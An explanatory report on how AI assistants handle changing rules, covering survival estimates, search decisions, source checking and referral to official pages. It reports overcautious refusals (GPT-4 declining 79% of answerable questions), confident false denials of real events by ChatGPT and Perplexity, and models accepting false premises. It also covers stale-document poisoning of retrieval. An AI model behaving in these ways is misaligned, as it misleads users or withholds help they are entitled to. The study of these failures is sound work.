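Many rules change on a schedule. Suppose a car park raises its charge every 1 April, and a model's training text ends on 30 April. The mean lifetime of a charge is one year, so on 1 March the following year the formula gives a 0.39 chance that the charge the model learned is correct. The actual chance is still 0.9, because the charge has not risen since the training text ended. On 2 April the formula gives 0.36, although the old charge is now almost certainly wrong.

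With announced changes and pilot schemes, the risk that a rule has changed also rises on particular dates. If the training text says that a new rule starts in June, the old one is fairly safe to rely on until then and doubtful afterwards. The old rule may still apply after June because the change may be delayed, as the EU's high-risk AI duties were. A pilot usually has an end date, when the rule either lapses or becomes permanent.

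Emergency rules change quickly at first and may then settle. The outright ban on liquids in the cabin in 2006 lasted about three months, and the "temporary" 100ml limit that replaced it is still in force at most UK airports. The word "temporary" in a rule is weak evidence about how long it will last.

The chance that a rule has changed can also depend on how long it has gone untouched. *Impermanent institutionalization* (Schulz, 2003) discusses studies in which small revisions became less likely the longer a rule had stood, while suspension became more likely. Schulz used a simulation to show how this could happen. An organisation that tolerates outdated rules stops repairing them, and eventually they are beyond repair. A rule that nobody has revised for years may therefore be close to being suspended.

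These cases all concern when a rule changes, but many amendments also make no difference to the answer. Section 1533 of the Thai code used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman" on divorce, and since 2025 it has divided the property equally between the spouses. Someone who asks whether two plots of land will be split in half gets the same answer under either text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues classed 331 of 759 court questions that relied on amended sections as involving only changes in wording. Thirteen models scored no lower on those questions when given the current text instead of the text in force at the time. On the other 428, where the rule itself had changed, their scores fell by an average of 0.45 points out of 10.

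If only a share q of changes affect the answer, the formula can account for this by dividing the mean lifetime by q. In the Thai data, q is 428 ÷ 759, or 0.56, which would raise the result in the 3-year example from 0.55 to 0.68. That share leaves out repeals and comes from court cases, so it may not fit a venue's rules. A change to a bag-size limit or a fee, for example, nearly always changes the answer.

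The formula also assumes that an outdated answer stays wrong, which is usually true, although ChatGPT's answer about Chilean visas became right again.

### Predicting how long a fact will last

A system could learn to predict a fact's lifetime from its wording instead of looking it up. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced this task, called fact duration prediction. For a statement such as "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens", the system should predict 4 years.

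The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, by adding the word "lasting" and two blanks to the end of each statement and having it predict a duration from the blanks. One training set came from Wikidata, a public database of facts with start and end dates, such as the 22 years the businessman Patrick Burns lived in Oshawa, Ontario. The other came from news stories that mention a duration, such as a goalkeeper's new 12-month contract. Wikidata was far more useful for this purpose. On facts from real search queries, systems trained this way came within 3 years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the average.

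Zhang and Choi then tested whether these predictions could correct the confidence of question-answering systems. They used 322 questions, 157 of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018, and two systems trained on answers from 2018. T5 answers from memory, and DPR retrieves passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. T5 got 36.0% right against the 2018 answers and 17.4% against the 2021 answers. DPR got 37.9% and 17.1%.

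Their confidence did not fall to match, so they became badly calibrated. *Calibration* is how closely the confidence of answers matches how often they are right. Zhang and Choi measured it by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so a score of 0 is perfect. They then multiplied each answer's confidence by the predicted chance that the fact would stay true over the three-year gap. This is the earlier formula with a learned prediction in place of the exponential.

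| Adjustment to confidence | Error for T5 | Error for DPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Every answer lowered by the same amount | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Each answer lowered by its predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Set to zero wherever the answer had in fact changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Zhang and Choi say that their method cuts the calibration error by 50–60%. In their results, it cuts the error by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. The last row of their results table shows cuts of 56% and 60%, but that row uses perfect knowledge of which answers changed.

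A bigger caveat, shown in the second row, is that most of the improvement came from lowering confidence in every answer. The individual predictions added little, especially for DPR, and barely improved the ranking of answers. For T5, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 77% of the time, both before and after the adjustment. For DPR, the figure rose from 63% to 65%. But both systems got most questions wrong even in 2018, and predictions about change can't identify answers that were never right.

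The method also ignores when a fact began. The systems' answer to when a volcano last erupted in Iceland was 2010, and the duration model reasonably predicted that this answer would last 10 years. But by 2021 the answer was already more than 10 years old, and a new eruption replaced it that March. Zhang and Choi leave facts that change at regular intervals, such as an annual fee, to future work.

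For comparison, they gave the same questions to GPT-4 in May 2023, telling it the date and its training cutoff, September 2021. It declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. A model that cautious avoids stale answers but also withholds many good ones.

The closest successor is *RecencyQA*, a set of 4,031 questions. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts them into twelve classes by how soon their answers are likely to change, from within an hour to never. The best of six models, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class 52% of the time and came within one class 79% of the time. For rules, an error of one class can matter a lot, because "within a few years" and "after many years" are adjacent classes that could easily mean 0.55 and 0.86 in the example above. The labels came from another model, Llama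 3.3, and agreed with human judgement on 76% of a sample, but nobody checked them against records of when the answers actually changed.

Piryani and colleagues also tested questions whose rate of change depends on circumstances, as with emergency rules. One example is the Olympic medal table, which changes hourly during the Games but not between them. They gave Gemma 3 each question in two situations where the correct rate-of-change class differed. It chose correctly 47% of the time in one situation and 45% in the other, but in both only 15% of the time. Two unrelated guesses would both be right about 21% of the time, so the model seems to have kept the same estimate when it should have changed it. The models tested are fairly small and old, and current ones may well do better.

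A simpler task is to predict whether an answer can change at all. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) built EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 factual questions in seven languages, for *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* Most of the questions came from people using an AI chat assistant, and linguists labelled each one "evergreen" or "mutable". The team trained a small classifier on 3,487 of them and tested it on the rest. It reached an F1 of 0.91 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses). GPT-4.1 scored 0.81 when asked directly, the best prompted model (Llama 3.1 70B) scored 0.875, and random guessing scored 0.64. The classifier's mistakes included treating the number of books Stephen King has written as fixed and the area of Liechtenstein as changeable.

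A small program can therefore beat a large model at spotting questions whose answers change. This helps a general assistant, which also gets questions about chemistry and history, but it helps little with questions about rules. Almost every institutional rule can change, so even a perfect classifier would put the voting age and a car-park charge in the same class, although the charge changes more often.

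Others have kept the exponential formula and tried to supply the lifetimes. *ANML* (2026), a proposal for attributing credit in machine learning, lists half-lives for different fields, meaning the time in which half the value of a piece of knowledge is gone. They run from about 700 years for mathematics to 1.4 years or less for news, with nothing for rules, and they look like assumptions rather than measurements. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) goes further and fits lifetimes to data:

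lifetime = exp(θ₀ + θ₁v + θ₂σ + θ₃vσ)

Here v is how often a system observes a fact, σ is how often the observed value turns out to be different, and the θs are numbers fitted to past observations. The formula is useful for rules because it treats v and σ separately. People mention the 100ml limit constantly, but for most of the time the limit has existed, that was no sign that it was about to change.

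### Why a confident answer can still be stale

A model's uncertainty about an answer is only weakly related to whether that answer changes over time, so it is a poor substitute for knowing a rule's lifetime. Pletenev and colleagues tested eleven models on 400 questions, half of them evergreen. They calculated the average entropy over the words of each answer, and also perplexity, a related measure of how improbable those words were according to the model. The correlations between these measures and whether the question was mutable ranged from 0.17 to 0.35. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation.

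In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) studied answers that had changed, whereas the previous test concerned answers that could change. They asked six small open models, with cutoffs from 2022 to 2024, who led governments, coached teams, chaired organisations and owned companies. For questions about years after a model's cutoff, they tested whether various measures of uncertainty could pick out the facts that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measures scored between 0.49 and 0.57. On average, the models were less certain of stale answers than of correct answers about unchanged facts, but they were more confident in 31% of the stale answers than in the typical correct one.

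A model is confident in an answer when its training text repeats that answer consistently, and text written before a rule changed usually states the old rule without hedging. The model can therefore give a fluent and very confident answer based on a lapsed rule that thousands of pages once described correctly. High confidence is weak evidence that a rule is still in force, though low confidence is still a reason to doubt the answer.

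Elbadry and colleagues did find a signal in the models' internal activity. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on this activity as the models began to answer, using labels that recorded which facts had changed by April 2026. The probe scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on facts it had not seen in training.

They describe the probe as detecting whether a fact has changed since training, but a model can't contain news it never read. The probe is more likely picking up things that make change probable, such as the kind of post or how long someone had held it. Their best evidence against this comes from giving pairs of models identical questions about posts that changed hands between the two models' training cutoffs. The probe for the older model gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. But the newer model's training text could have covered the change, so we would expect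 a difference even if the older model had no information about what happened later.

If the probe is in effect estimating volatility, it could still be very useful for rules. Building one would require access to a model's internals, which users of commercial assistants don't have, and a large record of which rules changed and when. It would also need testing on rules, because football coaches and heads of government change for different reasons than parking charges do.

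## When should an assistant look a rule up?

An assistant that has estimated how likely its remembered rule is to be wrong still has to decide whether to search. Searching takes time and money, and the answer may still be wrong afterwards. A search is worthwhile when

(error from memory − error after search) × harm of a wrong answer > cost of the search

Each error is the chance that the answer is wrong, and harm and cost are in the same unit, such as pounds.

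### A worked example

Suppose the question is about a date 18 months after the training cutoff. The earlier survival calculation gives a 0.45 chance that a remembered rule is wrong if such rules last 3 years on average, and 0.14 if they last 30 years. Suppose also that a search leaves a 0.05 chance of error and costs 5 pence, including the value of the person's time.

| Average lifetime of the rule | Harm of a wrong answer | Expected saving from a search | Worth 5 pence? |
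|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | £200 | £80 | Yes |
| 30 years | £200 | £18 | Yes |
| 3 years | 20 pence | 8 pence | Yes |
| 30 years | 20 pence | 1.8 pence | No |

The search breaks even when a wrong answer would cost about 13 pence for the 3-year rule and 56 pence for the 30-year rule. Questions about visas, fines and confiscated luggage nearly always have more money than that at stake, so an assistant should normally search when asked about a rule.

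Five pence is a high estimate of the price of a search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) put the fee at about one US cent per question. But an error rate of 0.05 after a search is optimistic. In Kale's tests, GPT-5 with search got 9% of questions about fixed facts wrong, and 29% of questions whose answers had changed since its cutoff. Weighting those figures by the chance that each rule has changed gives error rates of about 0.17 for the 3-year rule and 0.10 for the 30-year rule. With £200 at stake, a search saves about £56 for the 3-year rule and £8 for the 30-year rule. With 20 pence at stake, it saves 5.6 pence and 0.8 pence respectively, so at five pence a search, all four decisions stay the same. This is a rough check, because Kale's questions were about matters such as who runs a company, and local rules may be harder to find.

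When memory is more reliable than search, as it sometimes is, the left side of the formula is negative, and higher stakes make searching an even worse choice. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe 500 things that people had mentioned in real chats, with and without a web search. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave highly factual answers from memory in 150 cases, and searching made 48 of those answers less factual. Searching improved 154 of the other 350.

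### What the formula leaves out

How much a delay matters depends on the person. Someone planning a holiday won't mind waiting a few extra seconds, but someone at the front of an airport security queue may throw away a bottle before the answer arrives.

The privacy risk of looking a rule up is hard to estimate. A search sends words from the conversation to a search engine, so a search about whether a country admits visitors with a criminal conviction could reveal the conviction. The assistant can reduce this risk by searching for the country's entry rules without mentioning the conviction.

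People also rarely mention what is at stake. Someone asking about a 200ml bottle could be carrying shampoo or a prescribed medicine. The break-even points are so low that the assistant doesn't need to know the stakes precisely. It can assume the usual stakes for that kind of question and skip the search only when the matter is clearly trivial.

Finally, the formula counts every wrong answer as equally harmful. A traveller wrongly told that the liquid limit is 100ml decants some shampoo unnecessarily, while one wrongly told that it is 2 litres loses the bottle. A wrong answer may also do more harm after a search because the model sounds more confident. Kale asked four models how confident they were in answers to questions about fixed facts. Their calibration error was 0.08 to 0.14 without search and 0.17 to 0.27 with it, because access to search made them overconfident.

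### How assistants decide whether to search

Companies do not disclose exactly how their assistants decide when to search the web. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), most use automated routing based on the wording and context of a question, because searching every time would be slow and expensive.

A developer can instruct a small model to search for anything that postdates its training cutoff, as *FutureMind* (2026) does. A developer can also train a model to search when it is unsure of its draft answer, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls adaptive retrieval. Both methods work less well for rules, because a model can miss that a question is time-sensitive and can be very confident in an outdated answer.

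Kale measured how often models fail to search when they need to, in tests run in August 2026 for a revised version of the paper. The answers to the 288 questions had changed after the models' cutoffs, and the questions included cues such as "currently". GPT-5-mini answered 12.5% of them without searching, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 6% without searching. All of those answers were wrong. Questions about rules often lack such cues, so assistants may well fail to search more often when answering them.

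Models also search when they don't need to. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the questions and scored 0.85 out of 1, the same as without any search. Someone who knew in advance which searches would help could have raised the score to 0.94 by searching on 39% of the questions. So GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but often on the wrong questions.

The researchers trained small classifiers on the internal activity of six open models to predict when a model needed help. For most of the models, the classifiers predicted this better than the model's own answer when asked. Predicting whether a search would help was much harder, because that depends on what the search returns. In the formula, this means the error from memory is easier to estimate than the error after a search.

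*Search, Do not Guess* (2026) recommends that small models always search, because they have too little knowledge to judge well when they need to. For questions about rules, larger models should usually search too, since their knowledge may be out of date.

### One question, two answers

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several AI assistants about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied that there had been an invasion. The version *Wired* used had a training cutoff of September 2024, and *Wired* called such answers "expected behavior". Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google did not make the mistake.

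The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. This is the most plausible explanation, although OpenAI could have changed how ChatGPT routes questions in those two days, and a single question can't show how often ChatGPT is inconsistent.

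Perplexity, an assistant that advertises live web results, told the user that a true premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. It added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Jesse Dwyer, a Perplexity spokesperson, told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system used less computing power on the answer, which could then have come from stale data. The Tow Center argues that a product is defective if it is advertised as having live search but doesn't use it for a plain question about current events. Users can't see how the system routes their questions, so they can't be expected to allow for it.

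An assistant trained on the old rule could give the same kind of reply to a traveller who mentions that Edinburgh has dropped the 100ml limit. People who mention a change have usually heard about it somewhere, so a claim that contradicts the assistant's training data is a good reason to search. The claim may still be wrong, so the assistant shouldn't accept it without checking.

### Why a search can still give the wrong rule

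The best evidence on live search comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026), a Stanford-led audit of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, the researchers generated 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's coverage by six regional BBC News services. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points on the questions about the US and Canada.

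These scores are probably higher than an assistant would get on local rules. Someone asking about a rule doesn't supply five answer options, and accuracy dropped 16 to 17 points when the team removed the options for a day. BBC News is also easier to find than a notice from a small airport. Even within the BBC's coverage, the chatbots scored 79% on questions from the Hindi service, against 89% to 91% on the others.

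The chatbots made 1,497 errors, which three language models sorted by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot had found little or no relevant information, and in 33% it had found a page on the right topic but with different details. These shares are approximate, because all three models chose the same cause for only 54.5% of the errors. Chatbots that found the right source almost always gave the right answer.

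The team also tested questions that contained one false detail. The accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. An assistant may therefore agree with a traveller who wrongly believes that a limit has ended, even if it can search.

Pages about another place are a likely source of wrong rules. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), which summarizes the audit, describes a case in which a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. An assistant could similarly answer a question about Manchester Airport from Heathrow's page. The risk is greater when the venue has published no rule. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search improves answers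 to answerable questions but makes models worse at declining unanswerable ones.

Third-party summaries cause a different problem, because they can go out of date while the official page stays correct. Chatbots rely on them heavily. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site overall, while GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cited it. The BBC's restrictions on AI companies copying its pages may partly explain why it was cited so rarely. An official body that blocks AI companies may also leave assistants with blogs and news reports. An assistant that answers only from official pages, such as the British government's GOV.UK Chat, avoids the problem of outdated summaries.

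Old guidance can also rank highly in search results. In Kale's tests on changed facts, the four models got only 61% to 71% right. For three of them, outdated, low-quality or insufficient sources caused 40% to 48% of the errors that followed a search, and badly worded searches caused 39% to 45%. (This excludes GPT-5, whose shares add up to more than 100%.) Kale then sent every question to Google and gave the models a summary of the top two results, which raised accuracy to between 85% and 91%. Missed searches can explain at most 12.5 points of this gain of about 20 to 25 points, so most of it must have come from finding or presenting better material.

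In tests for *HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated information, old passages lowered accuracy even when the current ones were also provided. The old passages did more harm than finding nothing relevant.

Undated pages make old guidance hard to spot, and an assistant may read a cached copy that a search engine saved before the rule changed. None of these studies measured the effect of cached copies separately. A "last updated" date helps only partly, because correcting a typo can change it.

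Assistants can also mistake an announcement for a rule in force. In the audit, only 1.5% of errors came from dropping or misapplying a qualifier such as "proposed", and 1.8% from confusing dates or giving outdated information. Suzgun and colleagues think the second figure is too low, because errors they attributed to using the wrong source often also involved confusing dates, such as the date of a decree and the date of the vote before it. Both kinds of error are probably more common in questions about rules, where the answer often depends on whether a text is in force.

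### Do rankers prefer recent dates?

Some search systems use a language model to rank results, and the dates on the pages can affect the ranking even when they are irrelevant to the question. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. They then gave the passages false publication dates one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank them again.

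The false dates moved the average date of the top ten forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. The passages were one year apart, so the new top ten came from up to about five places further down the list on average. This typical effect is modest, since a ranker that sorted purely by date would have moved the average by 90 years, but individual passages moved by up to 95 places.

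In a second test, the researchers took pairs of equally relevant passages and gave the one the model preferred a date of 1980 and the other a date of 2025. This reversed the preference in 9% of pairs for Qwen2.5-72B and 25% for LLaMA3-8B. Larger models were generally less affected, and all the models tested are now old.

Some preference for new pages is useful when a question is about today's rules. It does harm when the question is about a past dispute, or when last week's blog post outranks a two-year-old official page that still applies. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested a ranking method that combined relevance with date. When the dates were accurate, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the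 ranking.

### When memory and the page disagree

An outdated page can cause a model to get a rule wrong even when it can answer correctly from memory. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where an official answer had changed. They selected the questions that a model answered correctly from memory, gave it an outdated document, and counted how many answers became wrong. In an experiment with about 50 questions per model, 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. When the instructions also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their answers from memory, the error rates rose to 66% and 75%.

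Developers have good reason to give such instructions, because they stop a model from using its own stale knowledge, but they also make an outdated page more dangerous. Strong models are vulnerable too. An outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found similar deference to plainly false text. When given a false sentence, such as one about who directed a film, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. These rates fell to 85% and 84% when the models had first given their own answer. The models followed false text less often on well-known subjects. That helps when a page is wrong, but it could also lead a model to reject a correct page announcing the end of a well-known rule, such as the 100ml limit.

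*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports that supplied text had the least influence on models' answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Institutional rules are among the facts that change, but the 97% to 100% figure suggests that models seldom ignore a current page, so trusting an outdated one looks like the bigger risk.

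If a page disagrees with what an assistant remembers about a rule, the assistant should check further rather than automatically prefer either one. The rule may have changed, or the page may be old or about somewhere else. Agreement is weaker evidence if the page is older than the assistant's training cutoff, because the assistant may have learned the rule from that page, and both could be out of date.

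### How to check a page

A passenger whose bottle was confiscated at Inverness Airport on 5 June 2024 might ask whether staff applied the right limit. A search returns the Department for Transport's 7 June statement about the return of the 100ml limit. The assistant can check the statement in five steps.

1. Issuer: find out who makes or applies the rule, and whether they published the page. The department did, so the statement passes. If the page were a blog post, the assistant would look for the original.
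2. Place: check that the page covers the right site, country and kind of person. The statement names six airports, and Inverness is not among them. The assistant searches again and finds a notice from HIAL, which runs Inverness.
3. Effective date: find when this version began to apply, which may differ from the date of publication. The notice is dated 10 June, but the 100ml limit returned on 9 June.
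4. Date at issue: compare it with the validity interval. The passenger lost the bottle on 5 June, before the 100ml limit returned, so the assistant needs the previous version, which allowed 2 litres from 1 June. If the person gives no date and the rule has changed recently, the assistant should ask for one.
5. Signs of replacement: search for the rule's name with words such as "suspended", "postponed" or "replaced". Nothing replaced the 2-litre limit before 9 June, so the passenger has a good case.

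The whole procedure appears to be untested, but good evidence supports making the dates explicit. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old text with two different question dates, one when the text still applied and one after it had been replaced. The dates alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the text had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. An assistant should therefore write out "this version applied from 1 to 8 June 2024" before answering, or let a program compare the dates, as date-filtered retrieval does for statutes.

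The fifth step needs a new search. In Kale's tests, GPT-5's answers were 81% accurate after one search and 69% after two, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 76% accurate after one and 27% after two. This is probably because models search again when a question is hard, so it is only weak evidence against a second search with a different purpose. Even three searches at a cent each would cost less than the 5 pence in the worked example.

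Some pages will not satisfy every step, no matter how often the assistant searches. For example, Gatwick's undated page can support an answer about a flight next week, but not one about a bottle that staff confiscated in June 2025.

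## When should an assistant send people to the official source?

A passenger who lost a bottle at Gatwick in June 2025 can still ask the airport which limit applied that day, even though its web page gives no dates. An assistant that can't settle a question about a rule can at least point to someone who can. A *referral* directs a person to the *official source*, the text or page where the body that makes or applies the rule sets it out. A referral can accompany an answer or replace it. *Abstention* means declining to answer.

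### Which source is official?

Several sources may have some claim to be official. From most to least authoritative, the usual order is:

| Source | What it settles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | What the law requires | Hard to read, and often leaves details to others |
| Regulator's guidance | How the body that enforces the law interprets it | Can lag behind the law or leave out exceptions |
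| Operator's own terms | What a venue or company adds to the law, and what it promises customers | Can't permit what the law forbids |
| Staff at the door | What happens on the day | May be mistaken, and may have no power to change the rule |
| Third parties, such as blogs and general AI assistants | Nothing, though they can help people find the other sources | Bind nobody |

The order is different for purely private rules. The journal *Science* decides for itself whether authors can use ChatGPT, so its own policy comes first.

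Operators can usually be stricter than the law but not more lenient. New York's city council passed a law in 2020 requiring businesses to accept cash, according to The Markup's March 2024 investigation *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. A restaurant there can require jackets, but it must accept cash even if it posts a "cards only" sign.

Staff rank low as a source on the rules, but they decide what happens on the day. If a security officer wrongly enforces the 100ml limit at an airport that has dropped it, the passenger still has to give up the bottle or miss the flight. Before flying, a traveller mostly needs to know what staff will do, but after a confiscation they need the rule itself.

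*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) treats text on a government website as the only authoritative answer to a question about public services. This is convenient for testing models, but such a page usually describes a rule that another document creates, and the description can be wrong.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong official statement?

Charles Richmond, a former welder for the US Navy, had a disability pension because of poor eyesight and drove a school bus part-time. Until 1982, he would have lost the pension only if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay two years in a row. An amendment that year made a single year enough. In 1986, Richmond had a chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him the two-year rule and gave him a form stating the same rule. The Office of Personnel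 Management (OPM), which ran the pensions, had written the form in 1981, when it was correct. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986, which put him over the limit, and lost six months of his pension, or $3,993.

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that bad advice from an official could not entitle Richmond to the pension he claimed, because the Constitution lets the Treasury pay out money only as a statute authorises. The Court also worried that making the government pay for such mistakes would lead it to give the public less free information. It left open whether a wrong statement could ever bind the government in other kinds of case. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, applied the same reasoning in *Munns v. Office of Personnel Management* (1993) to a claimant who blamed a misleading official form.

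Companies have less protection. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. The following February, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

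In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer named Moffatt sought damages over incorrect information from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments, finding that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never gave the tribunal a copy. Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

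The chatbot in the Air Canada case may have been repeating a script that someone at the airline wrote, although people often cite the case as a warning about AI. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal's reasoning would apply whether the chatbot followed a script or used AI to generate its answers. Similarly, the British guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* says businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another firm supplies the agent.

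A customer who relies on a company's own page or chatbot may have a claim against the company if the information there is wrong. A customer who relies on ChatGPT's summary of the same policy probably doesn't, because the company never made the statement. Someone who relies on a government page may have no claim even though the page is official.

### The cases for and against referral

The official source has authority, it is usually updated first when a rule changes, and someone is answerable for it, at least if it belongs to a company. A general assistant has none of these advantages. It also can't see whether a council has granted someone an exemption, which the council's staff can check.

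Many people turn to an assistant because they couldn't find or understand the official page. The British government's website, GOV.UK, has over 700,000 pages. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), an article by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, cites a government figure of more than 100,000 helpline calls a day. A link to the site is little help to someone who has already searched it without success. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some people who tested the government's own assistant said an answer had saved them a call.

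An assistant's answer may be only modestly more useful than a good link. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record of the tool from October 2025, states that people found the tool faster and easier than browsing the site alone, but only comparable to the site's search box.

Giving an answer with a link seems to combine the advantages of answering and of sending people to the official source only if they follow the link. Some users in an early pilot of GOV.UK Chat dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name, according to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a wider tendency to follow wrong advice from automated systems, because people miss the signs of error or trust the system over their own judgement.

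Majithia and colleagues point out that abstaining keeps a model from spreading wrong information, but one that abstains too often leaves people to find everything themselves. The eleven models they tested abstained on only 0% to 1.4% of questions generated from GOV.UK pages when they had no example answers to follow. The detector used to count abstentions mistook about 0.7% of ordinary answers for abstentions, and only one model, Kimi-K2, clearly exceeded that rate.

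Those figures don't show how often the models referred people elsewhere, because an answer that included a disclaimer or suggested consulting an expert did not count as an abstention. The team also adjusted the reference answers to avoid unnecessary deference to other authorities. But the models did sometimes answer when they should have held back. For example, the Open Data Institute, which co-led the work, reports that Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, where it is not.

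### Answer, link or neither?

A rough calculation helps to compare the options. Suppose that everyone who reads the official page gets the rule right. The chance that a person ends up acting on a wrong rule is then

- with an answer and a referral: chance the answer is wrong × share of people who don't check it
- with a referral alone: share of people who give up on the page × chance that they then guess wrong

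Suppose an assistant's answer is wrong 10% of the time and half of the people check it. If the assistant gives only a link, suppose 30% of people give up, and half of those guess wrong. If it declines to answer and gives no link, suppose 60% give up. These shares are invented, but they show what the choice depends on.

| Situation | Answer with referral | Referral alone | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
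| As above | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| The answer is wrong 29% of the time | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| The person has no time to read a page | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| People who give up play safe, so only 10% of them go wrong | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

In Kale's tests, GPT-5 had a 29% error rate on facts that had changed since its cutoff. At that rate, an answer with a referral is better than a bare link only if about half of people check the official source. At a 10% error rate, it is better even if nobody checks.

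The table leaves out the size of the harm because it multiplies every column equally. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to withhold an answer, but they do change how people behave. Someone about to sign over a house will probably persist with a difficult page, which makes a link alone safer than it would be for a parking question. That person is also more likely to check an answer, which makes answering safer too.

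How an assistant should refer people to the official source depends mainly on whether a mistake can be undone. If it's easy to undo, such as bringing the wrong form to a council office and returning the next day, an answer with a link is enough. If it isn't, the assistant should still answer but identify what the person needs to confirm before acting. A traveller with three months to go before a flight can ask the consulate about a visa, but one already in the security queue can't read a page of guidance, so a bare link is nearly useless. The assistant should give that traveller its best answer and suggest asking an officer before the bag goes through the scanner.

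A bare link does best in the last row, where people without an answer take an easy precaution, such as decanting shampoo into a small bottle. But an assistant could recommend the same precaution along with its answer. Referral alone is easier to justify when a question depends on facts only the institution has, such as whether it has approved an application. Giving neither an answer nor a referral makes sense mainly when the assistant has no reliable answer and can't identify who is responsible for the rule. Even then, it can say what kind of body to look for.

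### An assistant confined to official guidance

GOV.UK Chat applies these choices across a whole government. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built a first prototype in July 2023 and has since run two large public pilots. In one, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and in the other, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks. The service became available to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

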